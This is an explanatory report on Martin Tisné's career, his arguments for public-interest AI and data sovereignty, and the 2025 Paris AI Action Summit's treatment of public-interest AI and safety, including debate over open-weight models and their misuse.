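# Martin Tisné on public-interest AI and the Paris AI Action Summit

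## Tisné's roles and the summit he worked on

Martin Tisné is a philanthropy executive who works on how societies govern artificial intelligence. He runs AI Collaborative, an initiative of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. He was France's envoy for public-interest AI at the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. He also founded and chairs Current AI, a nonprofit partnership of governments, foundations and companies that began work the same month.

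Public-interest AI is AI built and governed to benefit the public, such as through better health care or services in neglected languages, rather than mainly for private profit. Current AI, a partnership created to fund it, launched at the Paris summit.

### From open government to AI

Tisné studied at Oxford and the London School of Economics, according to a profile on geopolitique.eu, and came to AI from open government, the movement to make states publish what they do and what they spend. According to *Martin Tisné*, his speaker biography from the Paris Peace Forum, he co-founded Publish What You Fund, which campaigns for transparency in foreign aid, and Integrity Watch Afghanistan, an anti-corruption organisation. He also founded and led the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, through which the largest funders of open-government work coordinate their giving.

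The best known of these projects is the Open Government Partnership, in which governments make public commitments on transparency and work on them with civil society groups. More than 70 countries have joined. The Paris Peace Forum calls Tisné the partnership's founder, "alongside the Obama White House". But according to the partnership's own *Martin Tisné*, he incubated the project while directing the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, helped to found it in 2010 and 2011, and then held a civil society seat on its steering committee until 2016. "Helped to found" is the safer wording, since the partnership has less reason than a conference host to overstate his role.

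He also initiated the International Open Data Charter, a similar charter for the G8 and a G20 commitment to open data principles, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Martin Tisné*. (The Paris Peace Forum lists the G7 instead of the G8.) Open data is data that anyone may use and republish. Governments sign up to such charters voluntarily, and nobody can compel them to follow through. Current AI is similar in that states, donors and companies join by choice, and Tisné also brought to it his interest in data as a shared resource.

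By 2014 Tisné was an investment partner at Omidyar Network, the investment and grant-making firm of Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, where he led policy and advocacy strategy for its governance work, according to OKFestival's *Martin Tisné*. He then moved to Luminate, another Omidyar Group organisation, and ran its data and digital rights, Europe, and policy teams. His title there was managing director according to the Open Government Partnership, and vice president according to the geopolitique.eu profile.

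Tisné worked on AI well before the Paris summit. In a television interview that Luminate posted as *Martin Tisné Discusses Recently Launched Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund*, he presented a fund that Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation and the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman had started for research on AI in the public interest. He also sits on the board of the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil society together. Its *Our Team* page lists him as a director from AI Collaborative, alongside directors from Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Ford Foundation.

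### AI Collaborative and who pays for it

Tisné has been chief executive of AI Collaborative, an Omidyar Group project, since November 2023. The Omidyar Group's *Initiatives & Grants* describes the project's purpose as helping to regulate AI "based on democratic values and principles" and ensuring that the public has a voice in that regulation. It does not list how much the group spends on the project.

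Press accounts differ on which organisation it belongs to. In the Fortune report *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, Kahn (2025) placed it inside Omidyar Network, which is one organisation within the wider group. The group's own listing is better evidence on that point.

AI Collaborative's budget is unknown. InfluenceWatch's *AI Collaborative*, a profile on a partisan conservative website, lists an initial endowment of $30 million from Omidyar Network, but the December 2023 announcement it cites does not mention AI Collaborative. In that announcement, Omidyar Network (2023) committed an initial $30 million to the responsible development of generative AI, with the money going to other organisations. They included the AI auditor Humane Intelligence, the AI Now research institute and the technology institute of the American trade union federation AFL-CIO.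 InfluenceWatch seems to have confused this grant programme with a separate initiative that started at about the same time.

On 1 November 2023, Omidyar Network and nine other American foundations pledged a combined total of more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest (Omidyar Network, *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, 2023). AI Collaborative was not part of that pledge, but Tisné took up his post that same month, when large donors began to treat public-interest AI as a field of its own.

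### Envoy for one theme, chair of one organisation

Tisné was one of five thematic envoys for the Paris summit, each responsible for one subject. They worked under Anne Bouverot, a computer scientist and former telecoms executive, who was in charge of the summit. She appeared before the French parliament's foreign affairs committee five days before the summit opened, and Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) gives her title as special envoy of the President of the Republic for the organisation of the summit. The podcast Computer Says Maybe gave Tisné's exact title in its notes that month, "Thematic Envoy to the AI Action Summit", and said he was in charge of all deliverables on public-interest AI. Tisné (2025) used the same title on his Bluesky account. Kahn and others shortened it to "special envoy", which makes his post easy to confuse with Bouverot's. Bouverot has kept a presidential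 post since the summit, and Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot* lists her in 2026 as the president's special envoy for artificial intelligence.

Tisné founded Current AI and chairs its board, but he does not run it day to day. Current AI (2025) quoted him as founder when it announced its launch on 11 February 2025, and that July he reposted its notice that it was looking for its first chief executive. The job went to Ayah Bdeir, who had founded the educational electronics company littleBits and then led AI strategy at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Both the *Biography* on her website and The Next Web's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (2026) name her as chief executive.

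According to Kahn, AI Collaborative was also one of Current AI's first funders. So in February 2025 Tisné led one of the donors, was responsible for public-interest AI on the French side, and had founded Current AI, which was to spend the money. Foundations often build coalitions this way, and the overlap probably helped to get the partnership started in time for the summit. It also makes him an interested party when he describes how well the partnership or the summit has done.

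### From Bletchley Park to Delhi

Paris was the third in a series of international AI summits. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, such as using a model to help with a cyberattack, or loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. Bletchley focused on these two dangers in the most capable models, according to *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration, leading companies made voluntary commitments, and several governments set up AI safety institutes to study the risks.

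South Korea hosted the next meeting in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Companies signed further commitments on the safety of frontier models, so safety was still central. But Pouget noted that the Korean hosts had already dropped the word "safety" from the title and added innovation and inclusion as aims. The shift away from safety that critics associate with Paris had begun before Tisné and his colleagues held their summit.

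France also made the meeting much larger. Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries. Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Bouverot told the parliamentary committee that the aim was to make AI more concrete by showing its uses in health, industry, climate and education. She also stated an economic aim, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. She had earlier co-chaired a national commission that, in Pouget's reading of its report, largely dismissed the dangers of frontier models as hype and suspected that rules to address those dangers would protect the dominant American companies.

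The organisers divided the preparation into five themes. The outline in the table comes from the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

| Theme | Envoy | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Martin Tisné | Shared data, open models, citizen participation |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Safety and security, cyber risks, manipulation of information |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Effects on jobs, dialogue between employers and workers |
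| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Adoption by business, copyright, AI's use of energy |
| Global governance of AI | Henri Verdier | Coordination of existing international bodies |

Safety was part of one of the Paris summit's five themes. Poupard was in charge of that theme, and Tisné had no formal responsibility for safety. The main dispute about the summit came to be how far it had neglected the subject.

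Each envoy led a contact group of officials, companies, researchers and campaigners, and the groups had more than 700 members in total. A steering committee with representatives from some 40 countries and international institutions set their general direction. Tisné's group had more than 200 people and had met three times by the eve of the summit. Alongside it, the Paris Peace Forum ran a call for public-interest AI projects and chose about 50 from around the world. This work led to the plan for a new global "platform", the word the organisers used before Current AI had a public name.

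India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in Delhi in February 2026, although after Paris some European officials had told CSIS that they were thinking of asking for an end to the series because it had produced so few tangible results. Bouverot spoke at the Delhi summit on 20 February. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026), she argued that holding it in India showed AI to be a worldwide change and not the privilege of a few countries or corporations.

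### What counts as public-interest AI

In the press kit, the summit's organisers cited three problems to argue for public-interest AI: inequality between those who control AI and those who only use it, the concentration of progress in a few private companies, and missed chances to tackle problems such as cancer because data are scarce and projects scattered. They proposed funding what they called AI public goods, components that many people can reuse, such as well-structured datasets and open-source tools. They also counted the training of skilled people among these goods.

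The meaning of "public-interest AI" varies even within that one document. It is the name of Tisné's theme, one of five, but the pages on Poupard's theme call it the "overarching aim" of the whole summit and treat safety as a precondition for it. In the narrow sense, a government promotes public-interest AI by funding datasets and tools, while in the broad sense almost any well-meant AI policy counts. The American foundations' pledge of November 2023 was closer to the broad sense, since it included workers' power, fair elections and international rules. The meaning of a related term, "public AI", also varies. Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* describes a community in which some people work on access, others on accountability to the public and others on permanent public goods.

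In his statement in the press kit, Tisné wrote, "Society must remain in control". His examples were whether AI helps more women or fewer to find work, and whether it improves or worsens equality of opportunity, which he called collective choices. By control he meant who makes these choices, though a reader who remembers the Bletchley summit might take thephrase as a warning about runaway machines.

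Much of the argument about who decides concerns the AI stack, the layers an AI service needs to run. The Next Web opens its article on Current AI with a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant and wants to know what is wrong with it. To answer her, a service needs chips and a data centre, or at least a capable device. It also needs data, here pictures of diseased crops and text in her language; a model, the software that has learned patterns from those data; and an application she can open on a phone. A public body might own the data and still depend on a foreign company for the model or the computing power.

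There is no agreed list of layers. *L'intelligence artificielle*, a May 2025 memo by France's Ministère de l'Europe et des Affaires étrangères, lists skilled people as a building block alongside chips, data centres, models and applications. In *Toward public interest AI*, the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes open technology for development, adds benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The choice of layers matters to funders because datasets are cheap compared with data centres. Tisné told Kahn in 2025 that data, not computing power, was the bottleneck.

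### Arguments, declarations and spending

Tisné's essays and interviews are one of three kinds of evidence on his project. They are the best source for what he argues and how his views have changed, but they cannot settle whether his argument is right. He produced many of them while raising money for the cause or representing a government.

Summit papers show what governments were willing to endorse, but they differ in weight. The press kit predates the meeting, so it records intentions. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a diplomatic text that covers only civil uses of AI. A country could sign it without spending anything or changing a law.

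Grants and working products come closest to showing what anyone did, but they take time to appear. Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after its launch in Paris. A grant also shows only that money was paid out, and doesn't establish whether it helped patients or farmers.

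## What Tisné argues in his own writing and interviews

Tisné's case for public-interest AI began as an argument about data protection. In 2020 he wrote about the harm that companies and governments can do with pooled data. By 2025 he wanted governments to pool more data for public purposes. In 2026 he extended the argument to the whole AI stack and to relations between countries.

### Collective data harm

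Tisné argued in *The Data Delusion* (2020) that privacy law gives each person rights over data about them, while companies make their money from patterns across millions of people. He compared data to carbon dioxide. Emissions from a neighbour's car and a factory on another continent affect people more than their own emissions do, and nobody can escape the problem by driving less.

An invented example shows how such harm can arise. Suppose 10,000 borrowers agree that a lender may study their application forms and repayment records. The lender finds that 120 (12%) of the 1,000 who live in certain postcodes and applied after midnight failed to repay, compared with 360 (4%) of the other 9,000. It decides to refuse anyone whose estimated risk is above 10%. A nurse who works night shifts then applies for her first loan. She has given the lender no records to study, but her form shows that she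 lives in one of those postcodes and applied after midnight. The lender therefore puts her risk at 12% and turns her down, although 88 of every 100 applicants like her would have repaid.

"We are prisoners of other people's consent," Tisné wrote. It would not have helped her if a random half of the 10,000 borrowers had declined to take part. The lender would still have had about 500 late-night applicants from those postcodes and about 60 defaults, the same 12% default rate.

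He calls this an inferred harm, because a system uses other people's data to place someone in a group. Existing law covers individual harms better, such as an employer rejecting a candidate because of the age in her file. Tisné also describes optimised harms, which come from the goal engineers set for a system. His example is YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which he says draws people towards more extreme material than they were watching.

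Tisné argues that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, does little about inferred or optimised harm. Its rules on automated decisions apply only if the decision is wholly automated, uses personal data and has significant effects. A lender might therefore avoid them by having a loan officer glance at the nurse's score. The law also builds each claim around a person who can show that she was harmed, and that harm is usually too small to be worth a lawsuit. Tisné noted that Facebook earned only about $10 per daily user in 2018, but $22 billion in total. The GDPR lets countries allow campaign groups to complain without a named victim, but only three of the EU's then 28 members had done so.

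The lending example also shows a drawback that Tisné does not discuss. The lender's estimate was right about the group. If a law banned using the pattern, the lender would have to treat everyone as carrying the average risk of 4.8%, and would probably charge the safer 9,000 a little more. Someone has to decide which inferences are fair. The comparison with carbon dioxide does not help with that decision, because an inference can harm one person and help another, while a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it.

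Tisné's remedy was a Public Interest Data Bill with three parts:

- **Transparency.** Companies and governments would open the data and source code behind high-risk algorithms, and publish assessments of their effects on groups before using them.
- **Participation.** The public would have a say before an algorithm came into use, and officials would have to do more than consult people and move on.
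- **Sanctions.** Regulators would get the money and staff to punish violations. Half of Europe's data protection regulators had five or fewer technical experts at the time.

The bill would also cover partly automated decisions and non-personal data. The lender would have to publish how its rule affected night workers, and the nurse could find out why it refused her. France's Digital Republic Law already gave people similar access to the data and weightings behind administrative decisions, but only in the public sector. A comparable American bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, stalled in Congress.

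Assessing effects on groups is harder than the bill implies. Tisné cited a British study of hiring software, in which the auditing tools could not accurately detect bias. He later repeated the general argument in MIT Technology Review. In its summary of that article, *Collective data rights can stop big tech from obliterating privacy*, Luminate stresses that governments need to regulate both data and algorithms.

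The law professor Asaf Lubin raised a different objection in *Collective Data Rights and Their Possible Abuse*, which addresses the wider movement that Tisné's paper belongs to. Under a group right, somebody has to decide who belongs to the group and speak for it, and often that will be a state. Lubin points to China, which has invoked sovereignty and non-interference while collecting face images, iris scans and DNA from Uyghurs. He also cites Kherson in Ukraine, where Russian forces made internet providers hand over their networks at gunpoint and then routed the traffic through Russia. He asks on what grounds anyone could object if each nation may decide collectively how to govern data. He wants collective rights to supplement individual ones, not replace them.

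This objection has limited force against Tisné's bill. He asked for both kinds of right, as in discrimination law, and most of his proposals put duties on whoever runs an algorithm instead of giving a group control over data. But in 2026 he spoke with interest about Māori data sovereignty, under which the Māori community has authority over any data involving Māori. Lubin's questions about who belongs to the group and who speaks for it apply directly to that model.

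### Data, computing power and small models

Tisné's main complaint in 2020 was that the people affected had no control over how others used data, which is compatible with his later wish for more shared data. In 2026 he gave the example of researchers looking for a cure for breast cancer, who would need records of how patients responded to treatment, and probably genetic data too. Patients would share these only if they trusted that doing so would not affect their insurance, mortgage or job. The public datasets he wanted therefore depended on protection against collective harm.

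In his February 2025 interview with Kahn, Tisné called data the bottleneck because much of the data that could help to treat cancer or analyse government policy is not on the internet. He said that governments hold some of it in forms the public cannot easily use, and that they could create other datasets that private companies cannot. He also argued for small, single-purpose models because they consume less energy and are easier to deploy safely. By "safely" he meant without amplifying bias or discriminating, so the claim does not cover deliberate misuse or loss of control.

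Two further aims were an open-source ecosystem and accountability, including audits of models and datasets. Tisné thought the market "could go either way", towards a few companies with proprietary models or towards wide access through open ones.

A year later he was more cautious about computing power. On 20 February 2026 he joined a panel in Delhi on funding access to compute, the processing power that AI needs. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), he called compute "critical" but said it was possible to overplay it. He worried that countries would build data centres and leave them mostly idle, as "white elephants", because they had no local data or useful applications to run. He said colleagues around the world had told him of such centres, but did not name one. He also called the lack of progress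 on sharing personal data safely "a complete tragedy", and admitted he had yet to see a data trust, in which a trustee manages data for its members, work at the scale he wanted.

Others on the programme gave compute more weight. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who led the summit's working group on access to AI resources, called compute "today's defining barrier". India plans to offer more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, as public infrastructure. Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan technology entrepreneur, estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million hours of GPU time a year and has about 5% of that.

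Her estimate is smaller than it sounds. One GPU running all year provides 8,760 hours, so about 285 GPUs in constant use would meet the whole need. She mentioned that the company Cassava was installing 2,000 GPUs in Africa, which at full use would provide seven times as much. But she also suggested that Kenya alone might need a 200-megawatt facility, enough to run tens of thousands of GPUs. Her estimate and the 200-megawatt figure cannot refer to the same need, so it is unclear from them how short of compute the continent is.

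Gitau did agree with Tisné about the order of work, and advised African governments to prepare staff, datasets and uses before spending heavily on a facility. In her work for the African Development Bank, she had seen it buy computers that nobody had switched on three years later. Vilas Dhar also warned that new data centres might bring local people few benefits. His support is weaker evidence because he runs the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, one of Current AI's main funders.

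Whether data or computing power is scarcer depends on what someone wants to build. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the foundation's technology chief describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Such a tool needs pictures of diseased leaves more than a large data centre. A country that wants to train a model to compete with the best American ones needs enormous computing power, whatever data it has. Tisné's claim is reasonable for projects like the cassava tool, the kind he wants to fund, but poor advice for a country trying to match the best American models.

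### Sovereignty as resilience

Tisné made his broadest argument just before the Delhi summit, in *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), an essay for the journal Grand Continent. "Non Aligned" refers to the Non-Aligned Movement of countries that stayed out of both Cold War blocs, not to AI alignment.

He divides the AI stack into four layers: infrastructure (chips and cloud services), models, data and applications. He thinks only the United States and China can aspire to own all four, because of the expense and because expertise and energy are unevenly spread. In his view, other countries, including France, Germany, Nigeria, India and Morocco, have more in common with one another than with either power, and should build a shared stack that each can adapt.

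This leads Tisné to think of sovereignty as a scale from fragile to resilient, whereas governments often take it to mean owning data centres and models at home. A country that depends on the choices of a few suppliers is fragile. Openness makes it more resilient because the country can study, change and share what it uses.

He wants governments to own the parts of the stack that they must control and realistically can, accept dependence where the risk of relying on foreign suppliers is smaller than the cost of avoiding it, and open the rest. States can also use their power to open a market, as Britain did with open banking, which lets customers share their bank data with other companies. But he does not work through a case, so a minister who accepted his argument would still not know whether the state should own a national cloud service or rely on foreign suppliers.

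Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, offer a more practical method. Their report, from the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, also finds that a fully sovereign stack is infeasible for almost any country. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which governments map their dependencies and reduce the worst ones through partnerships. For each layer a government should ask:

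1. Would a disruption here hold up the rest of the stack?
2. Could the government improve its position within about three to five years?
3. Are there real alternatives to the present suppliers?
4. If dependence is unavoidable, can contracts, a wider choice of suppliers or technical design reduce the risk?

For most countries, advanced chips would fail the second and third tests, so the sensible course is to limit the damage from a cut-off. Data in local languages would pass the second, since a government can start collecting them now. The method therefore leads to much the same priorities as Tisné's essay. Tanner and colleagues also think applications are what most countries have the best chance of controlling.

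Tisné's exception for the two superpowers is too generous, because even the United States depends on others, above all on Taiwan for advanced chips. Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) traces this dependence further, to the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the machines that make the most advanced chips.

The more serious difference is that they treat openness as one tool among many, alongside stockpiles, alliances, technical standards and public purchasing. Open software can free a country from a supplier that raises its prices or withdraws a service, but it cannot replace chips after an export ban. Chips, minerals and energy are physical goods that a country can't simply copy. Tisné's scale from fragile to resilient works for models, data and software, but much less well for the infrastructure they need.

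A shared stack would also need enormous sums and a way to make decisions. According to Brookings, supporters of a European stack hope for €300 billion over ten years, while five American companies planned to spend up to $320 billion on AI in 2025 alone. The same article raises the questions of which countries would join, how they would organise themselves and why they would choose this group over established suppliers. Tisné himself lists new forms of international cooperation as the one thing still missing.

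Brookings's donors include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which sell much of what countries would try to replace by building their own AI stacks. Tisné chairs an organisation that funds shared alternatives. Neither side would gain if every country built its own stack, so their agreement that it is a bad idea is weaker evidence than the facts about chip supply.

### Are models becoming commodities?

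The plan for a shared stack relies on Tisné's claim that models of comparable ability are well on the way to becoming commodities, products that buyers can swap for one another and choose by price. He accepted that important differences remain among the most advanced models, but he thought the product built around the model mattered more than the model itself for most public-interest uses.

One test is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model on their own machines. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the score of the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 and looked for the first public closed model to reach it. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, compared with 368 for the best closed model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached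 Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give somewhat different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison on 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar work.

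These results support Tisné's limited claim. Within a year, several suppliers are likely to offer what closed models can do today, often at a lower price. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that the open models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A health ministry that wants to summarise medical notes can usually wait a few months for a cheaper model. The claim is weaker where being first matters, as in scientific research or defence against hackers.

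The gap also leaves out who makes the open models. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warned in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that Europe would swap one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. This is awkward for a stack meant to depend on neither superpower, since the best open model is Chinese and its closest American rival comes from Amazon. Open weights reduce the dependence, because a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. But users still rely on the developer for the next version, which the developer may keep closed.

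These models also do not fully meet Tisné's definition of openness, which includes the freedom to study a model. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full information about training data that the standard open-source definition requires. A Swiss public consortium has released its model's weights, data and training code, so full openness is possible, but the strongest open models do not offer it.

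### The misuse objection

Open weights also help people who want to do harm. CFG points out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and that users can easily remove its safeguards. Thousands of such altered versions are already on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can block an abusive customer or correct a fault for everyone at once.

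Recent attacks have made this objection more pressing. Johnson (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a "marked" rise in AI-assisted attacks on 24 November 2026. The attackers were using software that lets AI agents do much of the work. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency said the costs had fallen largely because such software was widely available and because of "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers.

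The warning supports part of the objection. Open models made attacks cheaper, but the agency did not say how many attackers used them and how many bought illegal access to other models. It said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new capability. Organisations that followed established security practice were still much better protected.

The danger could grow as open models improve. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model was about half a year behind closed ones in cyber capability. That gives defenders some months to find and fix weaknesses with better tools before attackers can download similar ones. A shorter gap would strengthen Tisné's claim that models are commodities, but it would give defenders less time.

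Tisné does not discuss the misuse of open models in his 2026 essay, though he praises ROOST, a nonprofit that makes open tools for finding and removing abuse on online services. He mentioned ROOST again in Delhi, as one of the very few organisations that fund the neglected volunteer work open-source software depends on. ROOST's tools can help a website catch harmful material, but they cannot stop someone from running an altered model on a private computer. Tisné also told the panel that an open stack would not mean "anything goes", but he was talking about companies extracting personal data.

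His preference for small, specialised models suggests a better answer, though he has not given it himself. A model that only recognises crop diseases is of little use to a hacker. CFG proposes few restrictions on releasing weaker models, but would require developers of more powerful ones to show that they could control the risks before publishing the weights. Most of the small models Tisné wants to fund could probably be released under these rules, but the powerful general-purpose models that his shared stack would also draw on might not be.

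## What the summit record shows about public-interest AI and safety

The Paris summit papers say little more about misuse than Tisné's later essay does. In the press kit, the organisers listed three problems under his theme (inequality, concentration and missed benefits), all of which concern who gains from AI that works as intended. They left misuse and loss of control to Guillaume Poupard's theme, trust in AI. They wrote the list of problems in France's name, so it is better evidence of the French position than of Tisné's own views.

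### What governments signed

The firmest promise in the AI Action Summit statement concerns public-interest AI. The signatories announced a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", which became Current AI. It was to support existing projects and make them less scattered, helping with data, models, audits, computing power, staff and finance. A note in another copy of the statement lists nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. The signatories promised less on energy and jobs. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and recognised the need for a network of observatories to study its effects on work.

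Fifty-eight states signed the Paris summit statement, including China and India, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counted 61 countries and blocs. Several organisations also signed, including Hugging Face and the Partnership on AI, on whose board Tisné sits. By CSIS's count, the Bletchley declaration had 29 signatories and the Seoul declaration had 11.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit declaration. Britain's stated reason was partly that the text had too little about danger. A British spokesperson told the Financial Times that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". American officials reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral bodies, inclusivity, diversity and the environment instead.

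The signatories wrote only briefly about safety. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on it and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there. They also promised to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the text, which contains nothing on biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It also omits the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had coordinated and released a week earlier. CSIS concluded that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, which is slightly too strong because the text does mention safety, though it makes no new commitment on the gravest dangers.

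France may not have chosen every omission. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, the AI-risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in The Times that the United States had ruled out any reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Existential risk is the danger that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. The final text does refer to the UN and to AI and the environment, so if the report was right, the French ignored two of the three demands. They may have given way on existential risk, or may never have planned to mention it.

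### Bouverot, Macron and Vance

The main speakers in Paris played down safety in different ways. Bouverot did it by choosing other subjects. She opened the summit with sustainability, jobs and public infrastructure, according to a post by the scholar Kate Crawford, who was glad to see them raised. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that from the opening address onwards, delegates heard that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, but he did not name the speaker. The remark would fit the report of the commission that Bouverot had co-chaired, but that does not show she made it.

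Macron presented AI as a force for progress and announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. He also described a European model of AI that protects intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS noted that he left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, the ideas on which the European Commission had based its AI policy since 2020.

US Vice President JD Vance told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He argued that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would help the public or the company.

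Like Vance, Tisné worries about dominant companies, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Vance criticised the GDPR as a burden on small businesses, while Tisné had called for a further law in 2020 because he thought the GDPR was too weak.

### Tisné's own words on danger

On the morning the summit opened, Tisné asked on Bluesky what people would have done differently in 2010 if they had known how social media would affect democracy and society. This is an argument for acting early, which puts him closer to the safety advocates than to Vance. But the comparison works better for harms like those of social media, which built up gradually, often while the platforms worked as their owners intended, and which governments had years to notice.

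Two days before the summit he also wrote that AI's outcomes define its success, and in July of that year he wrote, "AI governance starts with the outcomes that matter to people". This is a sensible rule for most of what he wants to fund. A hospital trying out software for reading scans can count missed tumours before and after, and stop using it if the results get worse. But developers have to test before release whether a model helps amateurs make a biological weapon, because a single bad outcome could be a catastrophe.

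Just before the summit, Alix Dunn, the host of Computer Says Maybe, asked Tisné how he felt about it and what he hoped it would achieve. Her episode notes describe his work on public-interest AI but do not mention safety. A year later he recorded an interview for the Centre for Communication Governance's *Window of Opportunity* (2026). That episode's notes list "safe and trusted AI" between sovereignty and "democratising AI". The phrase can cover anything from biased hiring software to loss of control over AI, so it does not show which risks he considers gravest.

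Tisné came closest to discussing AI safety in his Grand Continent essay, where he had to explain that "non-aligned" was unrelated to AI alignment. He described alignment as a term specific to the "AI safety" movement (the quotation marks are his) and defined it as "technology that does what its designers intend it to do". A system could be aligned in this sense and still hurt the public, if its designers intended it to keep people looking at a screen for as long as possible. This may be why he puts his hopes in openness and shared control. But a system that stopped obeying its designers would be just as dangerous if a public body owned it. Tisné also wrote that the whole world faced an "existential moment". He mentioned reining in AI development "where needed", but the essay is about who controls AI rather than whether anyone can control it.

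English-language searches turn up no statement by Tisné on catastrophic risk, such as an AI-assisted pandemic or the loss of control over a powerful system. He may have made one in French or in a recorded conversation. His silence in Paris is consistent with the division of work among the envoys and does not show that he thinks these dangers are imaginary. The division of work explains less well why his 2026 essay also omits them, since it sets out how most of the world should organise its AI.

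### Did Paris abandon the work of Bletchley?

Many safety advocates were furious. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that Paris had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, said, "You cannot have innovation without safety." Both were speaking to the Financial Times, according to *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025). Tegmark's institute had urged countries not to sign the summit statement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. But he also wanted the next summit to discuss how democracies could keep their lead in AI, a topic that would suit Anthropic as an American AI company.

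Ó hÉigeartaigh made the most specific case that Paris sidelined safety. Bletchley, he wrote, had three aims: to put the study of risk on a scientific footing, to give companies a place to present and improve their safety plans, and to build cooperation between rival states. In Paris the organisers gave the International AI Safety Report a back room. Companies and researchers presented their safety plans and findings on new threats at hastily arranged events in hotels around the city. CSIS also found that the discussion of safety had moved to side events, and that many companies had kept their Seoul promises but used the main stage to show off new products.

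The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, went further and described the event as coordination against safety. Some of his anger was about a leaked draft of the statement, which he said did not mention transparency or previous commitments. The signed text mentions both briefly. He was more accurate about what had survived, which was the safety frameworks that every major Western developer had published by then. These documents set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do about them. Microsoft's, for example, requires tests on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and treats a model as high-risk if it can do several days' worth of a person's general work unaided.

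These frameworks are voluntary, and Mowshowitz gave four conditions for relying on such promises. The companies must be few, they must be willing to cooperate, outsiders must be able to see what they do, and governments must be ready to step in. He thought only the first roughly held. The best argument that Paris did real damage is that governments could have worked on the last two conditions there but only "noted" the commitments.

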